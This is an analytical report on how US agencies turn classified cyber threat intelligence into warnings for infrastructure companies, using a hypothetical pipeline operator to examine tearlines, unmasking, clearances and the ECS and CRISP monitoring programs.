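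Because of these limits, the person at a company who knows about a threat may not be the one who could find it. Suppose Corvane's head of security learns at a fusion center that a foreign unit has been inside at least one American gas company's network since the spring. The unit logs in between two and four in the morning, using the account of a firm that services gas compressors, and so far it has only looked around. No public alert mentions this. Corvane uses the same service firm. The person best able to spot an intruder is a control engineer who knows what normal maintenance looks like, but he has no clearance.

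On Wednesday she asks him to review the last six months of remote logins, 4,100 in all, for anything unusual. He has a broken compressor to deal with, so he checks 200 at random and finds nothing wrong. If the unit logged in 12 times, a random sample of 200 would miss all 12 about 55 percent of the time. If she could have told him the hours and the account, he might have had only a few dozen logins to check.

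She has some lawful options, but each is worse than telling him. She could order him to check all 4,100, which might take weeks, and he could still overlook logins from a genuine account with a correct password. She could ban remote maintenance at night, which would block this route but would not show whether the unit had already been inside. She could ask the agency for a version she is allowed to show him, and wait while officials decide what to remove. Or she could ask someone to nominate him for a clearance, which would probably take months.

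Officials dealt with part of this problem in the monthly briefings by tying the secrets to public alerts. If an alert had already described intruders using service firms' accounts at night, the briefing would have given her a reason to tell the engineer to start with that alert, and he could have read the technical details in it. This only works when someone has already published the details that matter.

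### Money for defenses and information in return

Kristina Walter, who directed the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, accepted most of this criticism on the same 2024 panel as Madsen. Her agency had realized that information "wasn't that useful" unless it could reach network defenders in unclassified form. She still thought it worth giving senior executives some context about the threat, so that they would support and fund their security teams. For the technical work, her center relied on about 10,000 exchanges a quarter between its analysts and the companies' own defenders, and she stressed that these did not involve executives.

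Briefing executives makes sense because they can often act without explaining their reasons. If Corvane's head of security asks for two million dollars to monitor the network overnight, a finance committee will want to know why, and she cannot give the real reason because it is classified. A chief executive who attended the briefing with her can approve the money himself, or at least tell the committee that he has heard the reason and finds it convincing. The committee would have to trust him, which is uncomfortable, but boards make many decisions in roughly this way.

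This kind of persuasion should matter most when a company cannot see the threat for itself. The banks hardly needed persuading in April 2013, because they had already spent millions of dollars and their customers had noticed the outages. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, is a much better case for a secret briefing. It breaks into American infrastructure and stays there quietly so it can cause damage in a future conflict. A company it has broken into might lose nothing for years and conclude that it has no problem.

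The most persuasive example comes from the Treasury. Shannon Corless, who led the department's intelligence office, told the panel that her staff had briefed cleared people from financial companies about Volt Typhoon. One company then checked its networks, found signs of related activity and began to remove it. The briefing seems to have led the company to act, but this is a single example from an official describing her own program. She did not explain how the company searched without copying secret indicators onto its systems. It may have used public guidance about the group, in which case the briefing's contribution was to prompt the search.

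The government has its own reason to want executives' help. Walter said her agency sees what foreign hackers do abroad but lacks the same view of American networks, so it depends on companies to report what is happening on theirs. In 2022 her analysts and their industry partners noticed a connection between equipment they knew to be Chinese-run and a US defense contractor, and warned the contractor within hours. The contractor cleaned its systems but reported two weeks later that the intruder was back. This suggested that the hackers were using a previously unknown software flaw, and the government and industry worked together on a patch.

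That success depended on the second conversation, and a one-day clearance doesn't provide for one. To keep the conversation going, the Treasury opened a suite in downtown Washington in 2024 where cleared staff from financial companies sit beside its officials, who share information with them every week and sometimes every day. A large bank with an office in the capital can easily send someone, but a pipeline company in Oklahoma would have to pay for a cleared employee to live in Washington.

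## How do agencies turn a secret report into a warning anyone can read?

Most people at a company like Corvane will never attend a classified briefing, so a secret warning can reach them only if an agency rewrites it. The rewritten version is called a tearline, after paper reports whose lower half was safe to tear off and pass on. The main rule is ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which dates from September 2012. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' public list of such directives still included it with that date.

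Under the directive, an intelligence agency should answer an urgent request for a tearline within 24 hours and a routine one within seven days. Neither GAO's 2023 audit nor the inspectors general's 2025 report gives a figure for how often agencies meet these deadlines.

### Who has to write one

A tearline gives the substance of a classified report without identifying the source, the method or other operational details. It can still be classified. A Top Secret report can have a Secret tearline, which Corvane's head of security could read but her engineers could not.

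An agency must attach a tearline to most threat reports it marks "originator controlled," which nobody may pass on without the agency's permission. It must also attach an unclassified tearline to raw threat information, which analysts have not yet evaluated, if the information identifies a specific American target, person, place or method of attack. The intercepted message about Corvane would qualify. National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily brief and finished assessments that draw on many sources are exempt from the first requirement, but their readers may ask for a tearline.

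Under the directive, the Corvane warning should leave the agency with an unclassified version already attached. But the agency may omit eight kinds of information, including anything that identifies the source, foreign government information that came with restrictions, and sensitive compartmented information. Whatever an agency learns by reading a foreign officer's mailbox would probably count as sensitive compartmented information, so it could lawfully omit nearly everything. For raw reports, the agency must indicate how credible the source is, with as much context as it can safely give. The directive otherwise sets no minimum content, so an agency could comply by writing that hackers threaten pipelines.

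A companion directive, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), covers how analysts should write reports in the first place. They should find out beforehand what level of classified information their readers may see. If similar information of similar credibility exists at two classification levels, they should use the lower one. So if a security company has already published the signature of a program the hackers use, the analyst should take it from there and leave out the mailbox. The tearline must also match the original's facts, confidence and expressions of probability, so an analyst may not soften "very likely" to "possible" to make the text look less alarming.

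### Tearlines, declassification and ordinary advisories

A tearline leaves the original report secret, while declassification removes the protection from the information itself. Under Obama's classification order, the decision to declassify usually belongs to the official who classified the information, a successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority. Officials can declassify information once its release would no longer do the damage they feared or, in exceptional cases, when the public interest outweighs that damage. Declassifying the whole Corvane report would expose the mailbox, so it would be a bad way to protect the company.

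Agencies also write advisories from evidence that was never secret, such as emails that victims have handed over, and these can be slow too. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Target US Election Officials with Invoice-Themed Phishing Campaign* (2022) warned of fake invoices emailed on October 5, 18 and 19, 2021. The first batch went to election officials in at least nine states and led anyone who opened the attachment to a website that stole passwords. The FBI published the warning on March 29, 2022, 175 days after the first emails and 161 days after the last.

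The notice gives no reason for the wait and no sign that secrecy caused it. The FBI based its assessment on reports of the phishing emails. The 24-hour and seven-day limits probably would not have applied, since Directive 209 excludes purely law enforcement matters. The notice still had some value because the FBI expected more of these emails before the midterm elections seven months later. It named two of the attachments but did not list the senders' addresses or the fake websites, so defenders had little to search for in old mail.

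### Rewriting the Corvane report

Suppose the Secret version of the Corvane report reaches DHS on Monday, May 4. It no longer mentions the mailbox and conceals the company's name. It adds that after logging in, the unit always installs the same small program, whose file signature a security company published last year. An analyst might turn the report into an unclassified tearline like this.

| Secret report | Unclassified tearline | Reason |
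|---|---|---|
| A source with direct access reported this on May 4 | The source is potentially credible | "Direct access" and the date would help the unit find the leak |
| A particular foreign military unit | State-backed hackers | Few people outside the unit know its plans |
| Will very likely try to enter the network of a US pipeline company | Will very likely target the US pipeline sector | The analyst may widen the target but must keep "very likely" |
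| By May 18 | (nothing) | Only the intercepted message gives the date |
| With a password stolen from a maintenance contractor | With passwords stolen from contractors | Many hacking groups do this |
| Through one brand of gateway, from one internet address | Through remote-access gateways | The unit has not used the address yet |
| Then install a program with this file signature | The same signature | A security company has already published it |
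| (no advice) | Reset contractors' passwords, require a second proof of identity and search for the file | The advice is ordinary good practice |

Everything left in the middle column is true, and a company that followed the advice immediately would probably stop the attack. But the tearline gives Corvane's head of security little reason to hurry. If 200 pipeline companies receive it, she might put the chance that hers is the target at one in 200, while the agency knows that Corvane is almost certainly the target. The source label doesn't help her much either. The directive allows only "undetermined" and "potentially credible" for raw reports, so the agency has to describe an officer's own email in the same words as a rumor from a fairly reliable informant.

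She searches for the file that afternoon and finds nothing, because the unit has not broken in yet. This reassures her. Resetting Corvane's 310 contractor accounts means telephoning every contractor, so she schedules the work for the maintenance weekend of May 30. That is a sensible decision given what she has read, but the attack will come at least 12 days earlier.

The agency could make the tearline more urgent without giving the date of the attack by asking companies to finish the reset by Friday, May 8. A foreign officer who read this might still wonder why Friday mattered. Putting a short deadline on every bulletin would keep this one from standing out, but companies would soon learn to ignore the deadlines.

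The agency would probably do better to send a more specific version to fewer people. Directive 209 tells writers to aim for the "broadest possible readership," but anyone who requests a tearline must name the intended recipients and may propose wording for a particular recipient. An FBI agent could then call Corvane and say, in unclassified words, that its contractor logins are at serious risk this week. The unit would not see that warning, as it would a public bulletin, but it might still notice when the stolen password stopped working.

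President Obama's February 2013 order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), gave the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to issue instructions for timely, unclassified reports that identify "a specific targeted entity." The government was then to deliver each report rapidly to the targeted company. The Defense Department already sends similar reports, which it calls Threat Vulnerability Reports, to companies that attackers have reached.

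### When the agency that owns the source objects

The agency that wrote the secret report must approve any tearline from it, even if someone else proposed the wording. Each intelligence agency must have a contact point for tearline requests. The requester marks each request routine or urgent. An urgent request must concern an imminent threat to Americans or to the country, which expressly includes critical infrastructure, so a planned break-in at a pipeline company would qualify.

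The agency may refuse, as long as it gives a reason. A refusal counts as a response for the 24-hour and seven-day limits. The requester can appeal to the head of the agency that refused, or to a senior deputy. If the two agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. The directive gives no deadline for either appeal.

In the Corvane case, suppose a DHS analyst sends a routine request on Tuesday, May 5. The agency refuses on May 12, the last day allowed, which leaves six days for two appeals and 310 password resets. If the analyst had marked the request urgent, the refusal would have come by May 6, leaving twelve days. Corvane cannot make the request itself because it does not know the report exists.

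The head of the agency that would lose the mailbox hears the first appeal, and so has a reason to uphold the refusal. The agency also has a fair case, because it knows best which detail would expose the source, and an exposed source can't provide a warning for the next pipeline company. The Director of National Intelligence is the first person in the chain who answers for more than one agency's losses, but an appeal may not get that far in two weeks.

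Directive 209 has quicker procedures for terrorism. The National Counterterrorism Center can convene the agencies involved to agree on wording and recipients. When DHS is preparing a public terrorism alert, agencies must supply tearlines by DHS's deadline. The directive has no equivalent procedures for hacking, but it requires agencies to prepare tearlines about any imminent threat immediately.

### Finding out which company to warn

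Before a DHS or TSA analyst can phone Corvane, another agency has to reveal the company's name, which officials call "unmasking." TSA officials told GAO that they had difficulty with this and that TSA could not inform companies without their names. GAO did not report how many requests agencies had refused or how many companies had gone without a warning.

On paper, ODNI's January 2018 *Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports* lets a federal, state, local, tribal or territorial body ask for a name withheld from a report. The body must identify everyone who would receive the name and explain, with facts, why each of them needs it for their duties. The head of the agency that circulated the report, or a delegate, decides. If another agency collected the information, that agency must agree too.

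In an emergency, an official can explain the need by phone, get the name at once and submit the paperwork within five business days. A "time-critical" need involving a significant risk to important US interests counts as an emergency even if no one's life is in danger, so an attack on a gas pipeline might well qualify. TSA's difficulty may therefore come from how agencies apply the rule, or from analysts not using the emergency option. GAO's account is too brief to show which.

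The limits on unmasking protect privacy by stopping officials from browsing intelligence reports to see which Americans foreigners are talking about. But a company that hackers plan to attack gains very little from having its name hidden from the officials who could warn it. The limits don't apply to people and companies that have consented to disclosure. Corvane would surely consent, but only someone who already knows its name can ask.

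Since the rest of the report stays classified, TSA may need one approval to learn which company to call and another for what it can tell the company, possibly both from the same agency. It could request both on the same day, since the rules do not require it to finish one request before starting the other.

### Do officials classify too much?

In December 2023, CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds* reported that officials from the Defense Department, the Treasury and ODNI had told the inspectors general that over-classification makes threat information hard to share. ODNI's complaint is notable because its director sets the rules for tearlines.

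The inspectors general recorded those complaints, but their own assessment was more favorable. In the 2025 report, IC OIG found that agencies had properly classified the indicators they shared in classified form during 2023 and 2024. The auditors interviewed officials and tested examples as needed.

The complaint and the audit can both be right. The auditors looked at information that agencies had shared, so their examples would not include a report that an agency had kept to itself. An agency can also properly classify a report in which most lines are harmless. The Corvane report is properly Secret, but the advice to reset contractors' passwords could be made public. A company would mostly care whether somebody separated that advice from the secret material in time, which the audit did not test.

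Treasury officials told the same auditors that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, and that when the agencies did declassify it, they often sent it without any context. A bank that receives only an internet address cannot tell whether hackers used it last week or two years ago, or whether an innocent company rents it now. If the bank blocks the address, it may cut off its own customers. An agency that removes everything sensitive from an indicator can therefore remove the context that recipients need to use it safely.

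Some delays come from computer systems. Commerce and Justice Department officials said their agencies had no way to move indicators from classified to unclassified systems, even to protect their own networks. In the 2023 report, Justice officials also said they lacked the facility clearance to receive some of the information.

### What the Treasury does for banks

The Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection gathers intelligence about threats to the financial sector, mostly from the department's own intelligence office. After the intelligence office verifies the material, the cybersecurity office rewrites it at the unclassified level and emails it to financial companies in notices, circulars and longer reports. The department has had written procedures for producing and sharing these documents since January 2022, according to an audit by its inspector general,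 Treasury OIG (2026).

This arrangement should save time because the people who write for the banks work in the same department as the people who can read the secret reports. A writer who wants to know whether an address is still in use can ask a colleague instead of sending a formal request to another agency. The auditors' interviews are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The office that writes for banks said it received adequate information on time, while the Treasury team that guards the department's own networks said information from CISA reached it several weeks or months after the attackers were active.

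There is less evidence that the notices protect banks. The inspectors general describe what the Treasury sends, but not how many banks changed a defense because of it or how old the intelligence was when it arrived. Some notices contain no secrets, because the office draws on reports from the banks themselves. Treasury officials told GAO that they struggle to build close relationships with every company in the sector, so a small bank may benefit less than a large one.

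### The releases before the invasion of Ukraine

American officials published intelligence about Russia's plans in the weeks before it invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. On February 3 they said that Russia was preparing to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as a pretext for war. On February 17 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that Russia would manufacture a pretext and then attack with missiles, bombs, tanks and troops, and that Kyiv would be among the targets.

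They were also quick to blame Russia for a cyberattack. On February 15, floods of junk traffic disrupted the websites of Ukraine's defense ministry and large banks. Three days later Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence and said that the United States had technical evidence linking it to the traffic. When Iranian hackers attacked American banks in a similar way in 2012 and 2013, the FBI was still refusing to name Iran publicly more than seven months after the first outages.

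The releases did not stop the war, though they probably made a staged pretext less believable. They were fast partly because the White House wanted them, so an agency worried about a source could get a decision from there. A threat to one pipeline operator would rarely get such attention from the president's staff. Officials also didn't have to unmask a company's name or choose a small group of recipients, because the warning was for everyone.

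Those who heard the warnings also had to take much of the evidence on trust. After the February 3 announcement, a reporter pressed the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for proof of the fake video, and Price would not go beyond his own statement. Governments could weigh the claim against satellite photographs of Russian troops, but Corvane's head of security has no such photographs of a hacking unit to check a warning against.

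### How long the rewriting takes

The published record contains deadlines, complaints and a few dates. In the 2025 report, the inspectors general counted sharing between agencies as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible," a standard that almost any delay could meet. Defense Department officials told them that other agencies sometimes took weeks to provide enough information to act on. None of these audits traced a secret report from the day an agency wrote it to the day a company received an unclassified version. The Ukraine statements don't show how long that process takes either, because officials did not say when they had obtained the intelligence.

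Each year ODNI publishes the total number of unmasking requests and how many agencies approved and denied, but the rule does not require it to publish how long agencies took to answer. The 2017 directive also requires agencies to report to ODNI every year on their efforts to make their analysis more useful.

When GAO recommended measuring the results of information sharing, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, objected that no validated measures existed and that developing them would probably take years. That objection is reasonable for measuring how many attacks a warning prevented, but the delay between a secret report and its release is much easier to measure, since an agency needs only two dates. Obama's 2013 order required DHS and the Justice Department to set up a system for tracking the unclassified reports that name a targeted company, from production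 to delivery. If they built that system, they could publish the typical delay without revealing any sources.

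## Can secret indicators protect a company whose staff never see them?

A service provider or laboratory with cleared staff can check Corvane's network traffic against secret indicators and block or report any match. This protects the company without anyone there needing a clearance, and without the agency first having to agree on unclassified wording for Corvane's engineers.

Two federal programs have tried this. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which DHS ran for all kinds of infrastructure, had about 15 participants in October 2022. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), for energy companies, has done much better. Its participants serve most American electricity customers, and it reported on Volt Typhoon seven months before the public warning. The approach can therefore help participating companies, but only against attacks that leave a recognizable trace in monitored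 traffic.

### How a secret indicator reached the filter

Enhanced Cybersecurity Services grew out of a pilot for defense contractors that the Defense Department and DHS set up in May 2012, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). In a February 2013 order, Obama directed DHS to extend the program to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

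Government agencies sent indicators to US-CERT, the DHS team that handled computer security incidents. Its analysts reviewed each one by hand to check that it was useful and to look for personal information. They sent the approved indicators over a classified link to commercial service providers that had passed DHS's security checks. The providers used them to protect paying customers, for example by stopping an email with a malicious attachment before it reached the customer's staff.

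An infrastructure company could also receive the indicators directly and use them on its own network. It had to meet the same security requirements as a provider, so it needed cleared people and approved systems. This arrangement is fairly close to the classified network that Robert Knake proposed for the most important companies.

The indicators could be classified as high as Top Secret with compartmented controls. A provider could therefore use details that Corvane's head of security, who has a Secret clearance, is not allowed to read.

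Suppose Corvane was already a customer when the report about it reached DHS on Monday, May 4. US-CERT sent out indicators three times a week, so if the next delivery was on Wednesday, the provider could start watching for the attackers' address 12 days before the May 18 deadline. Nobody would have to unmask Corvane, because the provider would check the same address for all its customers.

Whether this stopped the attack would depend on which traffic the provider checked. The foreign unit plans to log in through a remote-access gateway with a real password, so a filter that scans only email would miss the login.

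A filter can also block the wrong thing. In 2014 US-CERT had no means of validating the indicators it passed on. Corvane's compressor service firm might, for example, start renting a server whose address is on the secret list. If a compressor then fails and the service firm cannot connect, the provider may not tell Corvane's engineer which indicator matched or what the government thinks the address is for. He might spend hours testing his own equipment.

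The "black box" complaint about such services is that a company has to accept decisions it cannot inspect. This follows from the secrecy rules, since an indicator stays classified even after it has blocked something. It is much less clear how many customers left or stayed away for this reason.

### How the energy program works

CRISP gives companies people they can ask questions. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), through which the power industry shares security information, manages the program with the Energy Department. The department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory helps analyze the data using government intelligence.

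A company in CRISP installs a device that collects data from its IT network, according to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026). Analysts search the data for known hackers and for patterns across companies. The company keeps ownership of its data and can discuss the findings directly with the analysts. E-ISAC also posts findings on its private website, so energy companies outside CRISP can use some of them.

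Corvane's control engineer searched badly because he did not know the intruders' hours. CRISP could help with that search because it has the secret indicators and the traffic in the same place. If the laboratory had kept six months of Corvane's traffic, a cleared analyst could have looked for the service firm's connections between two and four in the morning. The analyst would not know which connections were ordinary maintenance, but could ask Corvane.

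The analyst would still have to be careful about what to tell the engineer, who has no clearance. The analyst might be able to say which computer to examine without saying why. But the engineer could perhaps work out the secret from that computer's records, so the agency that owned the source might want a say in the wording. A quiet report does give the intruders less reason to suspect a leak than an automatic block would, because they see nothing until the company acts.

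E-ISAC's chief executive described CRISP's best result to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025). The program began reporting on Volt Typhoon to its participants and the Energy Department in October 2022, seven months before CISA and Microsoft warned the public in May 2023. That is a long head start, especially against a group that breaks in and then waits. Ball said the early reports allowed utilities to strengthen their defenses.

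But he was also asking Congress to fund the program, so he had a reason to choose a flattering example. He did not say how many utilities found the group on their networks, or whether a secret indicator led to the discovery. The analysts may have noticed the pattern by comparing traffic from many companies, which would not require classified information. The example is good evidence that pooled monitoring works, but weaker evidence that secret indicators help.

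### Why so few companies joined

According to GAO, CRISP had 68 participants in June 2022, about 2 percent of the more than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas companies that could have joined. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services had 40 participants in May 2014 and about 15 in 2022, though the two audits may have counted them differently.

Frustration with the black box probably explains only part of this. The 2014 auditors blamed slow growth on weak outreach and slow security vetting. They reported complaints from service providers, who could see the indicators, but none from customers, who could not, so they might easily have missed customers' frustration. CRISP is a better test because its participants can question the analysts. If secrecy had been the main reason companies stayed away, CRISP should have attracted far more than 2 percent.

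In its early years, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services was also hard to buy. In March 2014 it had two working providers, and only companies in defense, energy and communications were receiving its services. DHS had signed agreements with 22 companies that wanted to become providers or use the indicators themselves, but most did not yet meet the security requirements. DHS could take eight months to vet a company, because it had to clear staff and premises and assess computer systems.

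The program required clearances of the provider instead of the customer. That should have been more efficient, since eight months spent on one provider could protect hundreds of companies, while a clearance for Corvane's head of security covers one person. But DHS mostly left providers to find their own customers. A provider with few customers had little reason to go through the vetting, and without more providers, most companies were unlikely to hear about the service.

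The data may have been the bigger weakness. One provider told the auditors that some indicators were redundant, and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS sent 50 to 60 indicators at a time, or at most about 180 a week. At that rate, the list of 130,000 addresses from the attacks on American banks would have taken almost 14 years to deliver. A secret feed can be valuable with far fewer entries, but only if commercial security companies don't already have them.

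CISA then stopped providing new classified indicators during the COVID-19 pandemic, which removed the main reason to buy the service. Customers were left paying for a filter that relied on unclassified indicators and aging classified ones. Low enrollment also meant that CISA learned less from participants' networks and so had less to share with the others.

CISA scheduled the service's retirement for fiscal year 2024, partly because so few companies had joined, and planned no replacement. The service has probably closed, since that fiscal year ended in September 2024, but GAO recorded only the plan. In fiscal year 2023, Congress had already directed CISA to offer infrastructure companies commercial shared services that detect threats, according to CISA (2025). These services presumably depend much less on government secrets.

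For CRISP, cost is a better explanation than weak data. E-ISAC charges a fee, though its guide does not state the amount. Since 2018 the Energy Department has helped smaller utilities take part through a program called CRISP +30, which has received about $3 million a year in the past. If the 30 in the name is the number of utilities, that comes to roughly $100,000 each. A small rural utility might struggle to pay that, and it would also need someone with time to read the analysts' reports and act on them.

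The companies that joined seem to be the big ones. According to Ball, CRISP participants serve more than 90 percent of US customers, so counting companies understates the program's reach. A utility with a few thousand customers could reasonably stay out and read the findings on E-ISAC's website, which is less trouble. Staying out is riskier for the small utilities that supply important military sites in remote areas, because the program doesn't monitor their traffic unless they join.

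In 2018 the Energy Department began a pilot to put CRISP's technology on oil and gas companies' networks, and Ball asked Congress to maintain or expand it. The 90 percent figure is for electricity, so it is little help in estimating how many pipeline operators like Corvane have the same protection.

Some companies may also dislike handing over their traffic. E-ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces mandatory security standards on the power grid. Ball stressed that E-ISAC is separate from the enforcement staff and follows a strict code of conduct. Even so, GAO noted that inspectors general have found some companies reluctant to share cyber threat information because they fear regulatory trouble or do not understand how the government will protect what they share. It is hard to say how much this matters for CRISP, since nobody has published a survey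 of the companies that declined to join.

### Threats that leave nothing to match

A filter can only catch activity that matches its indicators, and skilled hackers can avoid a match. Volt Typhoon connects through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, so its traffic may come from an address that was harmless last week. Once inside, it uses the tools already installed on the victim's computers. An analyst who studies a network for months might notice something odd, but a list of known bad addresses probably won't catch it.

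The equipment also has to be on the right network. CRISP monitors IT networks, while a pipeline company opens and closes its valves through separate control systems. CISA's voluntary CyberSentry program looks for malicious activity on control systems, so a company might need both programs.

A successful filter can also leave the company complacent. Corvane's chief executive might spend two million dollars on overnight monitoring after a classified briefing, but he is unlikely to do so if the provider blocks five state-backed attacks in a year and he never hears about them.

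Some threats never appear as suspicious traffic. North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers to apply for remote jobs at North American companies, often with invented identities and AI-generated video of their faces. Ball testified that E-ISAC had shared many of the false identities with its members, and that some members had reported receiving applications that used them. Most of its advice was for the people who do the hiring, and included stricter background checks, careful interviews, and training recruiters to notice inconsistencies.

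A traffic filter could not replace that warning, because the best time to stop such a worker is before the company gives him an account. Afterwards, the security team can still look for unauthorized remote-control software or connections through services that hide a user's location. But an employee whom a foreign service recruits after ten years at the company may use neither. She logs in from her own desk with her own password and opens files she is allowed to open. An AI developer would have the same problem with a recruited engineer who had access to its model weights.

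In such a case the company needs a name, or at least the job the foreign service is interested in. Only a person can pass that on, and the recipient must be free to tell whoever can check it. The same is true of a planned break-in. If the foreign unit paid a burglar to plug a device into a computer at one of Corvane's compressor stations instead of relying on passwords, the warning would have to reach the guard at the gate.

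## Is the shortage of clearances the main obstacle?

The shortage of clearances is probably not the main obstacle for most companies. A company with no cleared staff misses some warnings, and when officials cannot describe an urgent threat in unclassified words, its ability to defend itself may depend on having even one person with a clearance. But DHS clears hundreds of company staff a year, while five of the seven agencies that the inspectors general examined gave companies no classified indicators in 2023 or 2024. Officials and industry groups also mention money as often as secrecy when they list problems, and late or vague reports almost as often.

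### What GAO's 21 interviews can show

Those complaints come from GAO's 2023 audit, which drew on interviews with 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies. The outside bodies were two information sharing centers (one for electricity companies and one for state and local governments), four sector coordinating councils, and a body representing state, local, tribal and territorial governments. GAO asked open-ended questions about what helped or hindered the sharing of cyber threat information, sorted the answers into categories, and reported the problems that at least seven of the 21 organizations had raised.

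| Problem | Federal agencies (of 14) | Outside bodies (of 7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Lack of timely sharing | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Limited voluntary sharing | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Lack of actionable information | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The counts measure how many bodies raised a problem, not how much damage it does. Because the questions were open, a council that forgot to mention late warnings looks the same in the table as one that gets every warning on time. There are so few outside bodies that one changed answer would move their share by 14 percentage points. GAO picked them partly because they already had sharing agreements with agencies or ran threat information services, so a pipeline company that has never heard from an agency could be represented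 only through its council.

The secrecy category covers much more than clearances. GAO illustrated it with three complaints, and only the one about closed briefings concerned clearances. The other two were about concealed company names and restrictive markings on unclassified documents. So at most 13 of the 21 named clearances as a problem, and the real number could be much lower.

GAO also counted obstacles to sharing in both directions. The funding complaint was largely that companies lack the money or staff to share effectively with the government. Limited voluntary sharing concerns only what companies tell agencies, and all nine bodies that raised it were federal. The answers from the seven nonfederal bodies are probably the most useful for understanding warnings the government sends to companies. Four of them named secrecy, four named vague information and three named lateness, so the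 counts are too close to identify a main obstacle.

Twenty of the 21 said that strong relationships between agencies and industry help, more than agreed on any other point. Treasury officials said their relationships with the finance sector had helped, and one coordinating council praised the FBI for regular briefings. People who work in partnership offices would be likely to say this, but it fits the earlier cases, in which a follow-up conversation was often more useful than the classified information first shared.

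### Why the inspectors general found no shortage

In December 2025 IC OIG reported that agencies had authorized clearances for sharing with companies "as needed," which seems to contradict GAO's interviewees. But the auditors checked this by asking agency officials whether they had authorized clearances, and their list of methods includes no interviews with companies, so "as needed" reflects the agencies' own judgment of need.

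Suppose DHS receives 300 nominations in a year and approves 290. Its records would show that it had met nearly all the demand. But another hundred companies may have wanted a cleared employee and given up because someone wrongly told them there was a cap, and the records would not include them. The people GAO interviewed could have been complaining on behalf of those companies, so both findings can be true.

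The auditors also listed 14 barriers to sharing, and none is a shortage of cleared company staff. Congress had asked them about barriers between federal agencies, which weakens this evidence. Still, several of the 14 concern companies, so officials could have mentioned clearances.

The first group of obstacles involves reluctance. DHS said that some agencies prefer to share only with other agencies, and that others have policies limiting them to their own sector. The Justice Department said that some companies fear legal trouble, including antitrust claims, if they share. The 2015 Act had protected companies from such claims for eight years by then, so these companies either did not know about the protection or did not trust it. The Energy Department said that industry partners were fatigued because they receive more indicators than they can handle.

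Two of the 14 entries concern classification, and both affect agencies as well as companies. Secret indicators cannot cross to unclassified systems, and declassified ones arrive without context. The remaining eight concern technology and the quality of the information. The Defense Department has several data platforms that do not always exchange data easily, and security vendors have been slow to support the latest sharing format. The Commerce Department often could not tell whether an indicator was still relevant. In May 2023 the Defense Intelligence Agency received information from another agency that was too inaccurate to act on.

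Sending more data has not resolved these complaints. DHS received about 1.05 million indicators and defensive measures through its automated unclassified system in 2023 and about 10.3 million in 2024. A company that already ignores most of the data it gets will not benefit from ten times as much unless somebody sorts it first.

CISA's decision to abandon two classified systems is stronger evidence. In December 2023 it shut down Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, along with a similar system that protected federal civilian networks, and moved to unclassified services. Although it had plenty of cleared people and direct access to the secrets, it had concluded that the supposed successes of classified indicators did not justify the spending on technology and staff. But that conclusion covers lists of indicators that machines block, and it may not apply to a warning that names one company and one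 date.

### Removing one obstacle at a time

The shortage of clearances is the main obstacle if ending it would stop more attacks than removing any other obstacle would. For a warning to stop a break-in, an agency has to learn of the plan, find out and reveal which company is the target, and deliver the warning in a form the company is allowed to use. The company then has to act on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that foreign states plan 100 break-ins a year and agencies learn of 40. Agencies can name the target company in half of those, which leaves 20. A cleared employee or a good tearline gets the warning through in a quarter of the 20, and four of the five companies warned act in time. If more clearances fixed delivery completely, companies would stop 16 break-ins instead of four. If agencies could always name the company but delivery didn't improve, companies would stop only eight,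 so in this example the shortage of clearances would be the main obstacle.

Now suppose instead that agencies can name the company in only a quarter of cases, but delivery works three times out of four. Companies then stop six break-ins. Perfect delivery would raise that to eight, and perfect naming would raise it to 24. The audits don't give any of these proportions, and GAO's counts can't replace them. But we can take each explanation and ask what would happen to Corvane if it were right and the problem were fixed.

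If Corvane's control engineer and network staff all had Secret clearances, they could read the report on May 5, reset the contractors' passwords that week and watch the gateway themselves. That would be much better than having one cleared executive who cannot explain her instructions. But someone still has to invite them to read it, and a TSA analyst who cannot learn the company's name will not know whom to call. Most of the field officers GAO interviewed for its transport study had rarely or never shared anything classified with companies. In 2024 DHS cleared 396 company staff and shared no classified indicators. Some of the 396 presumably heard classified information at briefings, which the inspectors general did not count in the same way. Even so, the shortage of cleared people seems to have been a smaller obstacle than the lack of information shared with them.

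The best argument for clearing more people is still insurance against an emergency, since an unused clearance costs the government only one investigation.

**Too much secrecy.** Corvane would gain if agencies released the harmless parts of their reports sooner, such as the advice about contractors' passwords. It is less clear that releasing more indicators would help much. In 2018 Knake reported that only about 130 companies used the government's automated unclassified system, and he thought this was because companies could buy or find the same material elsewhere. ODNI has since started a program that supplies commercial threat intelligence to all 18 US intelligence agencies and offices, which suggests that vendors have information the agencies lack. Information that only the government has, such as the date in the Corvane report, tends to be secret for a good reason.

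Knake argued that US agencies still collect intelligence for officials rather than companies, as they did in the years after the Second World War, when only officials read it. Companies often find what they receive irrelevant, because the hackers who attack government agencies or the military may not be the ones who attack them. If he is right, a clearance mostly gives an executive access to intelligence about threats to other organizations.

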